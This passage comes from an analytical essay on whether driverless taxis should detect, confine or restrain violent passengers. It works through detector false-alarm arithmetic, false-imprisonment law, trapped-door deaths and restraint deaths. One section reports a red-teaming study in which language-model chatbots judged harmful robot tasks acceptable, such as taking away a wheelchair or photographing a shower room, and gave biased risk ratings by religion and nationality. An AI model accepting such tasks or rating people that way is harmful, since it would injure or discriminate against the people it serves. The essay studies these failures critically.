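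If the robot then fights back, it has no lawful basis, because the person's force was lawful. The robot would be in the position of a mugger who hits his victim for resisting. More accurate sensors would not help, because the robot could correctly detect that the person is attacking it and still have no justification for force.

Two people can also frighten each other by mistake. If two plain-clothes officers each take the other for an armed robber, a court may accept that both beliefs were reasonable, and each officer may have a defence. When a person and a robot misunderstand each other, only the person can be frightened or injured, which is a strong reason to make the robot give way.

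A car could easily cause such a misunderstanding. Suppose it leaves its route at night because a remote operator has sent it towards the police, as happened in San Mateo, and nobody has told the passengers why. One of them, A, decides he is being abducted and starts kicking the window and the screen. The software detects violence in the cabin and locks his belt. The car is now holding him against his will, which gives him a better reason to fight, and his struggling raises *p* further.

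A court might be less forgiving to A than the article suggests. The article deals with bystanders who know little about robots, whereas someone who takes driverless taxis every week can be expected to know that they sometimes change route. But few passengers know what their taxi does when an operator suspects them of a crime, so A's fear could still be reasonable.

The software usually cannot tell which of two passengers started a fight, but it can check its logs to see whether the car acted before A became violent. If A was calm until the car changed course or locked something, the software should not treat his attack on the car as evidence that he is attacking B. The car should then back off, as Rowe did. This is harder than it sounds for a robot. In another of the article's scenarios, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down to show that it is harmless, but the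 unexpected movement frightens the person more. A car can signal more clearly by stopping, unlocking the doors, turning on the lights and having a person explain what is happening.

If A's kicks are landing on B, B still needs protection, and giving way may not be enough. A is defending himself against the car and is not an aggressor, so the car could justify using force on him only as a choice of evils, with the harm to him counted in full. In the worked example, the car could then restrain A only if it was more than 75 per cent sure that he was hurting B, and it could never stun him.

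## How often would a machine mistake a harmless person for an attacker?

Every response in the worked example depended on *p*, the probability that one passenger is attacking another, and the example assumed values for it. A real car would have to estimate *p* with a detector, software that monitors the cabin and raises an alarm when the scene looks like an attack. The probability that an alarm is correct depends on both how good the detector is and how rare attacks are.

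### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ride in 100,000 contains an attack, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one harmless ride in 1,000. In a million rides, it would catch an average of 9.5 of the 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be 9.5 out of about 1,010, or less than 1 per cent.

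In general, if *b* is the share of rides that contain an attack, *s* the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless rides that set it off,

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Raising *s* hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every attack would be right in only about one of every 100 alarms. For half its alarms to be right, it could raise only as many false alarms as true ones, which is 9.5 per million rides, or one in about 105,000. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 105 times lower.

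If the car's only evidence is the alarm, the alarm's precision is the *p* in the rule. This table shows what the car in the worked example would then do if it gave full weight to an attacker's injuries.

| One false alarm in | Share of alarms that are right | Best response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rides | 0.9% | Do nothing |
| 10,000 rides | 8.7% | Stop and unlock the doors |
| 105,000 rides | 50% | Stop and unlock the doors |
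| 1,000,000 rides | 90% | Restrain |

With the original detector, the car should ignore the alarm. Restraining the passenger becomes the best response only when false alarms are rarer than one in about 316,000 rides. The table also overstates the detector's performance, because it assumes that *s* stays at 95 per cent throughout. Engineers usually reduce false alarms by setting the software to require stronger evidence, which makes it miss more real attacks.

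Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the invented rates, those rides would have included about 15 attacks and 1,530 false alarms. If the cars had stunned somebody at every alarm, they would have stunned about 50 harmless people a day to stop one attack every other day. The national figures would be higher, since Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

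The attack rate is the least certain number in the example. Uber's first American safety report gives some idea of the scale. It counted 5,981 reports of sexual assault, in five serious categories, across about 2.3 billion trips in 2017 and 2018, or roughly one in 385,000 trips. That count includes attacks by and on drivers, whom a driverless taxi doesn't have, and leaves out other violence and unreported incidents. If attacks were that rare, only about one alarm in 400 would be for a real attack.

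New York's police tested weapon scanners at subway stations in 2024. In 2,749 scans, there were 118 false alarms, and officers found 12 knives and no guns. If every knife counts as a weapon, about 9 per cent of the alarms were correct.

### Testing on the right footage

A test score can hide this problem because researchers usually test violence detectors on footage that contains far more violence than real life. Ming Cheng, Kunjing Cai and Ming Li assembled the RWF-2000 collection from surveillance videos, and half of its 2,000 five-second clips show violence. Their detector classified about 87 per cent of the test clips correctly. If it made mistakes equally often on violent and harmless clips, it was wrong about 13 per cent of the harmless ones. A harmless fifteen-minute taxi ride contains 180 five-second clips, so at that rate the detector would raise about 23 false alarms.

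Newer detectors do better, and a real system would wait for several clips in a row to agree, although neighbouring clips often lead to the same mistake. If each clip could set off the alarm, a limit of one false alarm in 1,000 rides would allow the detector to misjudge only about one harmless clip in 180,000. The test portion of RWF-2000 has about 200 harmless clips. Even if a detector judged all of those correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, by the statistical rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3/*n* when there are no errors in *n* trials.

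Detectors also tend to do worse on footage unlike their training data. Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues measured this in 2021 with software that recognises animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It did clearly worse on pictures from cameras it had not been trained on, although the animals were the same species. The view inside a taxi differs from a street camera's view in more ways than one forest differs from another, because passengers sit close together, seats hide their hands, and street lights sweep across them. A detector's good score on street fights is therefore weak evidence of how well it would recognise fights in the back of a car.

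A taxi company could measure its own false alarm rate fairly easily. It could run the detector in its cars without letting it trigger any response, and have people check the recordings of flagged rides. Waymo's California fleet completes about 315,000 rides a week. If that many harmless rides produced no false alarms, the rate would probably be below one in 105,000, by the same rule of thumb. Measuring how many attacks the detector misses would take much longer, because at the invented rate there are only about 15 attacks a month, and someone has to find the missed ones by other means, such as passenger complaints.

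### Alarms that people check

Waymo already has a similar system for medical emergencies, but people make the final decision. If a passenger does not get out after a trip, a remote operator talks through the car's speakers and looks through the cabin camera. The operator can't shake the passenger awake as a human driver could, so company rules often require a 911 call when nobody answers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said only about 3 per cent of such calls end with a trip to hospital.

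The operators were right that these passengers were not responding, but most were just asleep, and only about 3 per cent needed a hospital. So many false alarms are tolerable only because the response is mild, and nobody would accept them if it were an electric shock. Ditto Kasendar, a Los Angeles passenger who slept for nearly an hour after a six-minute trip, woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking whether he was all right. He said the experience made him more likely to use Waymo. False alarms burden the ambulance service more than the passenger, because Austin's dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack if the operator can't tell whether the passenger is breathing.

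People could check alarms about attacks in the same way. At one false alarm per 1,000 rides, Waymo's 4.08 million California rides between July and September would have produced about 4,100 false alarms. In the same period, Hubbard reports, its remote staff handled 161,824 stops where a car needed help. Checking the false alarms would have added less than 3 per cent to their cases, although each might take longer.

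If the checkers confirmed every real attack and rejected 90 per cent of the false alarms, the share of confirmed alarms that were right would rise only to about 9 per cent. To raise it to half, they would have to reject about 99 per cent of the false alarms, using the same pictures that had misled the software.

In October 2025, human reviewers failed to reject a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, who was 16, ate a packet of Doritos with friends after football practice and put the empty packet in his pocket. He was flagged by Omnilert's software, which the county's schools use to search the pictures from 7,000 cameras for guns. The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert's own staff "verified" the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colour of the packet and the way Allen held it,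 and said that most people would still take it for a gun. When the police showed Allen the picture, he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert won't publish the image, so outsiders cannot judge how much the packet looked like a gun.

The school district's security office then reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal told the school's police officer about the alert, and the officer called the county police. According to the district's first account, the principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled. Officers pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Allen's grandfather counted eight guns. According to district records cited by Particle News, a news summary service, the software flagged the packet at 7:04 p.m., staff cancelled the alert by 7:06, the principal reported it at 7:17 and the police arrived at about 7:23. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag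 mistaken for a gun* reports that county officials called for a review.

Two groups of people checked the Baltimore alarm, as Waymo's staff checked the toy gun in San Mateo, but the group that got it right did not prevent the harm. The police arrived about seventeen minutes after the alert was cancelled, and a phone call could have stopped them at any point in between. If a car's software had fired a stun device at 7:04, cancelling the alert at 7:06 would have been too late.

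Another Maryland school district, Charles County, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told the newspaper that this prevents miscommunication and that the district has had no false positives. But he also described asking principals to identify flagged pupils, and contacting their parents if they had been playing with toy weapons. He seems to count an alert about a toy gun as correct, but it would have to count as a false alarm for a machine that might use force.

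### Objects and intentions

Recognising an attack is harder than recognising a gun, which has a distinctive shape and can be examined afterwards, because an attack depends on what people intend and what they have agreed to. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) illustrates this with an invented case. A bystander reports trespassers in an abandoned building, and the police send in a drone before any officers. The drone finds a woman using a rifle to shoot at a man and stuns her. She is playing airsoft, a game in which people shoot each other with replica guns that fire plastic pellets. The drone mistook the replica for a real rifle, but it correctly detected that she was aiming at the man and shooting him.

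In a taxi, several kinds of harmless behaviour could look like an attack:

- Friends wrestle, slap each other or pretend to strangle somebody who is telling a bad joke.
- A passenger having a seizure strikes the person next to her, who then holds her arms or head to protect her.
- A drunk passenger falls onto a companion and ignores every spoken warning.
- A passenger having a panic attack hammers on the window to get out.
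- A passenger with Tourette's syndrome or cerebral palsy makes sudden movements that he cannot control.
- A woman punches a man who has been groping her under a coat, and the camera records only the punch.

Better cameras will not prevent all of these mistakes, because some rides are ambiguous even in a clear picture. Suppose that friends wrestle on one ride in 5,000, another invented figure, and that the detector cannot distinguish this from an attack. There are then 20 rides with wrestling for every ride with an attack, so even if the detector makes no other mistakes, only one alarm in 21 will be right.

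The punch poses a different problem, because the attack is real but the software may identify the wrong person as the attacker. Most violence detectors, including those tested on RWF-2000, report only whether a clip contains violence. A car that restrains people must also select a person. Suppose half of its alarms are right, and in real attacks it identifies the attacker correctly 80 per cent of the time. The probability that the passenger it selects is an attacker is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the worked example, that is too low to justify restraint even if the company gives an attacker's injuries no weight. If the car restrains the victim of a real attack, the victim is also less able to escape or fight back.

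Asking a question can clear up some ambiguous situations, as it might have in San Mateo. In December 2025 a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car detected what the company called "unusual activity", and the Los Angeles Times reports that a remote operator called to check on her and contacted 911. The software had detected only that something was unusual, which was enough because the next step was for the operator to talk to her.

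### Language models that rate strangers

Some engineers hope that large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can supply the common sense that a simple detector lacks. These models can take in a description of a scene and choose what a robot should do. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models treat people fairly and refuse harmful instructions. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* has since published the study (Lindahl, 2025).

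One test gave language models a sentence in which a security patrol officer judges a person's risk, and measured how likely they were to complete it with "low", "medium" or "high". The person was described in different ways, such as "a Muslim person" or "a British person". For Mistral 7B, an open model, the probability of "high" was at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people, and at least 0.5 for Black, Jewish and deaf people and trans women. Japanese, British and European people got the lowest ratings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rarely chose "high", but the probability was about 0.5 for an Iraqi person.

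These figures measure which word the model would write, not how often anyone attacks anybody. No sensible designer would ask a taxi's software to rate nationalities, but a model that interprets cabin video still receives a passenger's skin colour, clothing and accent, and may use them even if nobody wants it to. Suppose one group takes a tenth of all rides and its members set off false alarms three times as often as other passengers. That group would suffer a quarter of all false alarms. The overall false alarm rate could still meet the company's target, so the company would have to measure each group's rate separately to notice.

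In the second part of the study, the researchers described 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023 and asked whether a robot could do each task and whether it would be acceptable. HuggingChat, which used Meta's Llama 2, rated ten of the tasks acceptable, while ChatGPT accepted eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's CoPilot one. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, without permission. Three also rated it feasible to sort people entering a building into criminals and people who may come in, although nobody can tell from a person's appearance whether they have a criminal conviction.

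The models refused harmful tasks more reliably when the instruction named the harm. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. In a car, a model might similarly refuse to "assault the passenger" but accept an instruction to tighten a belt until he stops moving. The models made fewer mistakes overall when the researchers asked whether a task was acceptable as well as whether it was feasible. This fits the design of Arkin's ethical governor, in which a separate program is there to reject unacceptable actions.

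Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails even one task, and all four models failed. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to let a robot loose among people, but it does not produce an error rate. The researchers gave each safety prompt to each model only once under each set of instructions, they tested in text without physical robots, and developers have long since replaced all four models. The results therefore prove that these failures happened, but a taxi company cannot use them to estimate how often a current model would fail in the same ways.

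### Guards and police make mistakes too

One reply is that people misjudge each other too. Colledanchise mentions two cases. In Sweden, three police officers shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun. In the second case, an officer fired at an autistic man he thought was holding his therapist hostage. The man was holding a toy truck, and the bullet hit the therapist, who was lying on the road with his hands up. Colledanchise places this shooting in California, but it happened in North Miami, Florida, in 2016.

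People are also biased. In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues published experiments with a video game in which players had to shoot men holding guns and spare men holding other things, such as phones. Under time pressure, players shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. In later experiments, police officers made fewer mistakes than members of the public. A prejudiced language model is therefore not necessarily worse than a human guard.

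Comparing the detector's mistakes with those of police officers on a call is unfair, because the detector in the example watches everyone, while officers mostly arrive after somebody has reported trouble. A much larger share of the people they meet are therefore attacking someone. Suppose the car switches the detector on only after a passenger has pressed an emergency button, and one such ride in 20 contains an attack. With the same catch rate and false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right rises from under 1 per cent to 98 per cent. That figure is too optimistic, because rides on which people press the button are more chaotic than ordinary ones. If the false alarm rate on those rides were one in 20, half the alarms would be right. Even so, a company that wants trustworthy alarms would gain more by waiting for a passenger to ask for help than from almost any improvement in the software,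 although people can press the button dishonestly and some victims cannot reach it.

On rides where nobody has asked for help, the machine should be compared with an ordinary taxi driver. A driver who made 20 trips a day, five days a week, and hurt a harmless passenger on one trip in 1,000 would injure someone about every ten weeks, and no taxi firm would keep him. Drivers do better than this mainly because they hardly ever use force and will tolerate a lot of shouting and wrestling in the back seat. This restraint also means that they sometimes fail to stop a real attack, so a fair comparison has to count those failures too.

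The comparison should also give both sides the same information. A guard who is present can hear a tone of voice, smell alcohol and walk round to look at somebody's hands. A remote operator has roughly the same information as the software, so comparing those two shows which judges better. Comparing the software with a guard also measures what the company loses by having nobody there. A company could compare its software with its operators without hurting anyone, by giving both the same recordings of real rides mixed with attacks staged by actors. The recordings should include seizures, play fights and victims who hit back. Attacks should be about as rare as they are in real life, because operators who expect one in every second clip will report too many.

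## Is locking in or holding a person safer than hurting them?

Restraining a person or locking them in can kill them, and locking someone in without authority is usually illegal even if they come out unhurt. People who distrust armed machines often suggest, as a compromise, that a machine may hold a person but never injure one. The same intuition that holding is safer lay behind the harm values in the worked example, which were 10 units for restraint and 25 for stunning. Confinement seems even milder than restraint because it involves no physical contact.

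### When a closed door is false imprisonment

False imprisonment means intentionally confining someone without consent or legal authority. It is a civil wrong and, in many places, including California, a crime. The confinement has to be complete. An English court held in 1845 that men who blocked part of a bridge had not imprisoned a pedestrian, because he could go back the way he came. In most American states, the victim must also know about the confinement or be harmed by it.

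A person can be imprisoned without being locked in. In 1912 Maine's highest court held that the leader of a religious sect had imprisoned a woman on his yacht by refusing her a boat to the shore. A moving car can confine people in the same way, because they can't safely get out at motorway speed even if the doors are unlocked. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) describes how a Waymo carried Elliot Slade and his fiancé through the cones at roadworks and sped up, while a highway patrol car followed and officers shouted at it to stop. Nobody intended this, so it was probably not false imprisonment, but for a while neither the passengers nor the police could end the ride.

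A private party may sometimes detain a person lawfully. In California, anyone may arrest a person who commits an offence in their presence, but must normally explain the reason and hand the person to the police without unnecessary delay. For a minor offence, the arrest is lawful only if the offence actually happened. Shopkeepers have a wider power to hold a customer briefly on reasonable suspicion of theft, but taxi companies have no equivalent. According to the headline of Yahoudai's *Waymo Locks Two Rowdy Teens in Car Until Police Arrive* (2026), Waymo locked in the San Mateo boys, though the police denied this. If it had, it would have been detaining them for firing a gun that did not exist, but it might still have escaped liability because they happened to be drinking under age.

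The closest precedent is *Sindle v. New York City Transit Authority* (1973), which involved a school bus. In 1967, pupils on the bus were breaking lights and windows, so the driver skipped their stops and headed for a police station. A 14-year-old boy climbed partly out of a window, then fell or jumped, and the rear wheels ran over him. New York's highest court ordered a new trial because the judge had not let the defendants argue that the detention was justified. It held that a person in charge of a vehicle may reasonably detain people to prevent injury or damage, depending on the manner, the place and the practical alternatives. A robotaxi company could cite this ruling in its favour, but the boy's injuries also show that people will risk serious harm to get out of a vehicle that is taking them somewhere against their will.

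On the bus, the driver was plainly the detainer. Software cannot form the intention that false imprisonment requires, so a court would have to look for a person who did. If engineers write a rule that keeps the doors shut after an assault alarm, the company intends to confine whoever sets it off, much as the owner of a spring gun intends to shoot whoever opens the door. If a fault jams the door, nobody intends the confinement, and the passenger would have to show negligence instead. Yahoudai notes that California's duty of ordinary care extends to companies that operate autonomous vehicles. Even after a fault, a remote operator who sees a passenger pulling at the handle and decides not to unlock the door is confining that passenger from then on.

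### Doors that fail by accident

In October 2026, a San Francisco woman posted a video of herself stuck in the back of a Waymo at her destination, pulling a handle that would not open the door. According to Estado de Minas' *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho*, a support worker asked through the loudspeaker whether she had pulled it twice, then unlocked the car remotely. The report is based on her own video, and she said Waymo had not explained the failure. She was in no danger, but she got out only because the car had power, a working connection and a support worker to answer.

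A crash can remove all three. Many newer cars have doors that open electrically, with a mechanical release as a backup. Reuters' *Door handles behind China's record auto recall* (2026) reports that on some makes passengers can use the backup by pulling the ordinary handle twice, while on Teslas it is in the door pocket or under a panel and not clearly marked. Some cars have no mechanical release on the rear doors, which matters for a taxi because most passengers sit in the back. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a report by the American road safety agency, confirms that the 2022 Tesla Model 3 has no rear mechanical release.

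Being trapped in a car can be fatal. In November 2024 a Tesla Cybertruck hit a tree in Piedmont, California, at high speed and caught fire. A friend following them could not open the doors. He broke a front window with a branch and pulled one person out, but the other three died. The Spokesman-Review's *A friend tried to save them from a burning Cybertruck in California* reports that they died of smoke inhalation, with severe burns, and not from the impact. To open a rear door without power, a passenger had to lift a rubber mat from the door pocket and pull a cable underneath. One family is suing Tesla over the doors, and no court has decided the claim yet.

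Kovac (2026), in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*, reports that Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths in American crashes in which Tesla doors would not open. Digi24's *Mașini în flăcări, victime, anchete, procese peste tot pe glob* gives a worldwide figure of at least 28, based on publicly known cases. Working doors would probably have saved fewer people than that, since Heute's *Tesla-Fahrer kommen nicht aus Autos* notes that investigators have not shown in every case that the doors caused the death. Cases that never reached the news would raise the total.

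American law has mostly dealt with the danger of people being thrown out of cars, rather than trapped inside them. The federal standard on door locks and latches aims to stop doors from flying open, and it does not require a clearly labelled emergency release. In July 2026 NHTSA refused to open a defect investigation into the Model 3's releases but agreed to consider a rule requiring every car to have a "robust and obvious" way out. The lawyer Peter Kurdock told Kovac that other vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years. A House committee has advanced a bill that would force NHTSA to act, but neither chamber has passed it.

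China has moved faster, with a new standard that takes effect in January 2027. Every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release both inside and outside, according to Li (2026) in *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*. Models already approved have until January 2029 to comply. The inside handle must be clearly visible from the seat and within about 30 centimetres of the door's edge, according to All About Industries' *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*. In August 2026, Tesla and eight other makers also announced a recall of about 4.3 million cars in China. Tesla's remedy includes warning labels and software that lowers the windows after a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026).

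### A lock that opens for fires but not for attackers

These rules conflict with any plan to confine a violent passenger. A handle that always works by hand lets people out of a burning car, but it also lets an attacker run away. To keep the attacker in, the car would need something that blocks the handle, as a child lock does, and software to unblock it in an emergency. The software would have to recognise every emergency, including those that destroy its sensors or cut its power. Inventors have patented vehicles that lock people in, but an inventor can assume that the release will work.

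A medical emergency doesn't look like a crash, and the software may confine a passenger who is hammering on the window because he cannot breathe. If his heart stops, his chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points for every minute without treatment, including any time a paramedic spends waiting for a remote operator to answer.

A more basic problem with confinement is that locking the doors during an attack shuts the victim in with the attacker. Confinement makes sense only when the dangerous person is alone in the vehicle, and by then the people who needed protection are safe from him unless he follows them. The main remaining reason to hold him is to help the police catch him, which is a weaker reason to risk his life than stopping an attack.

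Exit doors in some American hospitals and shops suggest a partial solution. They stay locked for up to 15 seconds after somebody pushes the bar, then open regardless, and they unlock at once if the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. A similar delay would suit a moving car, because it would give the car some time to slow down before a panicking passenger could step out. The software would not have to judge who deserves to get out, although the delay would not hold an attacker until the police came.

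### What the limits for factory robots measure

Restraint acts on one person's body, so a belt could at least hold A without trapping B. The obvious place to look for a safe level of force is the limits for robots that work beside people in factories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published these limits in 2016 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and moved them into its main standard on industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that designers must now follow the method for limiting force, but the tables of values are in an informative annex, which is not mandatory.

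The limits distinguish between clamping, in which a robot presses on a body part that cannot move away, and a brief knock, after which the body part can move away. The 2016 tables allow a clamping force of 140 newtons on the breastbone, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase, 150 newtons on the neck muscles and 65 newtons on the face. InMotion's *Cobot Safety* notes that the limit for a brief knock to the chest is about twice the clamping limit. Designers are supposed to keep robots away from the head. Slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF describe impacts to the head and neck as not allowed, and the German accident insurers' body, DGUV, suggests restricting the robot's movement so that it cannot reach the head or neck.

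These numbers mark the point where contact starts to hurt. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people on 29 parts of the body to find that point. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says the researchers pressed a small plunger against the skin. Even for factories, the data are limited, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the specification treats its values as open to revision for that reason.

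Pain is the wrong measure of safety for a belt that holds someone down, because a wide strap spreads its load and can restrict a person's breathing before it hurts. The tables also don't show how the safe force changes over ten minutes, because a worker pinned by a robot is supposed to get free quickly. The Mainz volunteers were cooperating, and the study did not test what happens when a frightened person struggles against the plunger.

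A locked belt pushes back with as much force as the passenger puts on it. A healthy adult bracing his legs can easily push with more than 140 newtons, so a belt that holds him will exceed the limit. Lower forces can also be dangerous. Roberta Nelson Shea, a robot safety specialist, asked an industry audience in 2016 whether a weak robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. A gentle pull across the shoulder becomes dangerous if the passenger slides down and the belt crosses his throat.

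The standards were not written for restraining passengers. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the revised standard, excludes law enforcement, service robots in places open to the public, and machines that transport people. The second part (ISO, 2025) excludes hazards that arise when the public has access. A draft report on machinery in general, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, sets a much lower limit of 43 newtons for clamping and excludes risks that arise after the initial contact. Almost all of a restraint happens after the initial contact, so a company's claim that its belt meets factory robot limits would be very little evidence that the belt is safe.

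### Deaths after police restraint

Policing provides better evidence about holding people who struggle. In 2024 the Associated Press, working with university journalism centres and the television programme *Frontline*, counted 1,036 people in the United States who had died between 2012 and 2021 after police used force other than guns. The force included face-down restraint, punches and stun guns. The reporters obtained more than 700 autopsy reports or death certificates. Medical officials found that the force had caused or contributed to about half of the deaths.

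In many of the other deaths, drugs, heart disease or something else may have been responsible, although officials sometimes left serious force out of their findings. The count probably misses some deaths because some police departments withheld records. It also can't be used on its own to calculate a rate, since it covers only people who died. American government surveys suggest that police threaten or use force against about a million people a year, so roughly 100 deaths a year would be about one in 10,000. The million includes people whom officers only threatened, so the rate among those they held down is probably higher.

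Researchers disagree about how dangerous it is to hold someone face down. In 1997 Theodore Chan and colleagues restrained healthy volunteers face down after they had exercised on a bike. The volunteers' lungs worked less well, but their oxygen levels stayed normal. In 2012 Christine Hall and colleagues reported on 1,269 people against whom Canadian police had used force. Officers had put about 540 of them face down, and the only person who died suddenly was not in that position. But even with no deaths among those 540, the risk of sudden death could still be as high as one in 180, by the rule of thumb used earlier for detectors.

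The cardiologist Alon Steinberg proposed an explanation in 2021 that fits both the deaths and the reassuring experiments. Struggling hard makes the blood more acidic, and the body corrects this by breathing faster and more deeply. If a hold stops the chest from expanding enough, the acid builds up until the heart stops. This would not happen to healthy volunteers lying still, or to most people whom the police hold for a minute.

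Restraining a person in a seat can still be dangerous. In October 2010, three security guards held Jimmy Mubenga in an aircraft seat at Heathrow while Britain was deporting him to Angola. He was handcuffed and belted in, and passengers heard him shout that he could not breathe. An inquest jury found that the guards had killed him unlawfully, though a criminal jury later acquitted them of manslaughter.

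A 2017 Reuters investigation documented 1,005 people in the United States who died after police used Tasers on them. Officials had listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of those cases. Police often stun a person and then pin them, so neither count can settle whether stunning or pinning is safer. There is good reason to think that both are much safer than being shot, but that does not justify treating the harm of restraint as a small fixed number.

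In the worked example, a small risk of death changes when the car should restrain A. Suppose a death counts as 10,000 units of harm. If one restraint in 10,000 kills, the average harm to A rises from 10 to 11 units, and at full weight the car should restrain him only when *p* is above 0.83 instead of 0.75. If one in 1,000 kills, the average rises to 20, and restraint is never better than stopping and unlocking the doors.

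### How a hold gets tighter

Software may mistake a restrained passenger's struggling for aggression, as in the earlier example of the man who thrashed about. If it also tightens the belt in response, it could create the danger it is supposed to control:

1. The passenger pulls against the locked belt, and the software tightens it.
2. The tighter belt limits how far his chest can expand, just as his muscles need more oxygen.
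3. He feels that he is suffocating and fights harder.
4. The belt tightens again, until he stops moving.

Some simple arithmetic shows when this runs out of control. Suppose the belt starts with a force of *H*₀, each newton of hold provokes *k* newtons of struggling, and the software adds *g* newtons of hold for each newton of struggling. The force after each round is then

*H*ₙ₊₁ = *H*₀ + *gkH*ₙ.

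If *gk* is below 1, the force levels off at *H*₀/(1 − *gk*). A belt that starts at 50 newtons would settle at 100 if *gk* were 0.5, but at 250 if it were 0.8. It would stay below the 140 newtons in the factory tables only if *gk* were under about 0.64. If *gk* is 1.2, the force goes from 50 to 110 to 182 and keeps rising until the motor reaches its limit. An engineer can choose *g*, but *k* depends on the passenger and probably rises as breathing gets harder. A hold that was stable in tests with calm volunteers could therefore become unstable with a person who is choking. The simplest protection is to set *g* to zero, so that the belt never tightens in response to struggling.

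The machine must still decide when to let go. A rule that releases the passenger only once he is calm is dangerous, because he may stop struggling only when he loses consciousness. The software would need to measure the force on his body, the position of the belt, and whether his chest is rising and falling normally. Radar can detect breathing in a person who sits still, but thrashing would drown out the signal when it matters most. The software would also have to take account of what he says. In 2004 Gareth Myatt, who was 15, died while three members of staff held him in a seated position at a secure training centre in England. He had told them that he could not breathe, and one replied that if he was shouting, he could breathe.

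On these estimates, the car should release an attacker who says he cannot breathe, even though he could be lying to get free. If the car lets go of a real attacker and the doors are open, B's expected harm rises by 12 units, from 8 to 20. If a death is worth 10,000 units, the car should release him whenever the chance that he is dying exceeds 12 in 10,000, or about one in 830. Even a company that gave an attacker's death only a tenth of the usual weight should release him if that chance exceeds about one in 83. No sensor in a taxi could rule out a risk that small while he is shouting that he cannot breathe.

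A safer design would therefore release by default. The belt would need power to stay locked, so it would release in a crash or an electrical failure. It would also release after a short fixed time, or sooner if the remote operator's connection dropped or the software could not confirm that the passenger was breathing. Such a belt might hold someone long enough for B to get out of a stopped car, but not until the police arrived.

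### Holding people for their own good

The same devices can also protect the person they hold. Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, who study the ethics of robotics, discuss this in "The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies" (2010) and "Granny and the Robots" (2012). Few people would object to a robot that stopped a small child from running into traffic, but such a robot needs some way to decide which other activities are dangerous enough to prevent. An older person may want to climb on a chair to reach a shelf, knowing that she might fall. The Sharkeys worry that a series of reasonable safety rules could lead to robots that control the people they look after. A human carer can also be too controlling, but a carer who knows you and can change her mind is easier to argue with.

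Evidence from nursing homes supports caution about restraint. Staff have long used belts and bed rails to prevent falls. In a trial of 36 German nursing homes, published in 2012, Sascha Köpke and colleagues gave half the homes guidelines and training on avoiding restraint. Six months later, those homes restrained about 23 per cent of residents, against 29 per cent in the others, with no significant difference in falls or fractures. Bed rails can also be deadly. Between 1985 and 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration received 901 reports of patients caught, trapped or strangled in hospital beds, and 531 of those patients died. A vehicle that restrained a passenger could add two risks that these beds did not pose, because the passenger might fight the restraint and the software might misread the struggle.

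Suppose a woman with dementia is travelling alone in a driverless taxi and tries to open the door at 50 kilometres an hour. Keeping it shut while the car pulls over is easy to defend, because the danger is obvious and the confinement ends within a minute. Once the car has stopped by a busy road, she may still be in danger if she gets out. But software that keeps her inside would also have to confine a woman who is not confused and simply wants to leave, because the two could look the same on camera. Without locking her in, the car could choose a quieter place to stop, turn on its hazard lights and connect her to a person who can talk to her.

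## How could a defensive rule be exploited or misused?

The car's mistakes in the earlier examples were accidental, but some people will want it to make a mistake. If a car restrains whoever seems to be attacking another passenger, anyone can get an enemy restrained by making him look like an attacker.

People already use the police in this way. In December 2017 Tyler Barriss phoned the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, from Los Angeles and pretended to be a man who had shot his father and was holding his family at gunpoint. He was taking sides in a quarrel between two video-game players over a small bet. Officers surrounded the address he gave, and one shot and killed Andrew Finch, a resident who had nothing to do with the quarrel. Barriss needed no weapon because he could guess how armed officers would respond to such a call. A court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

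### Staging an attack

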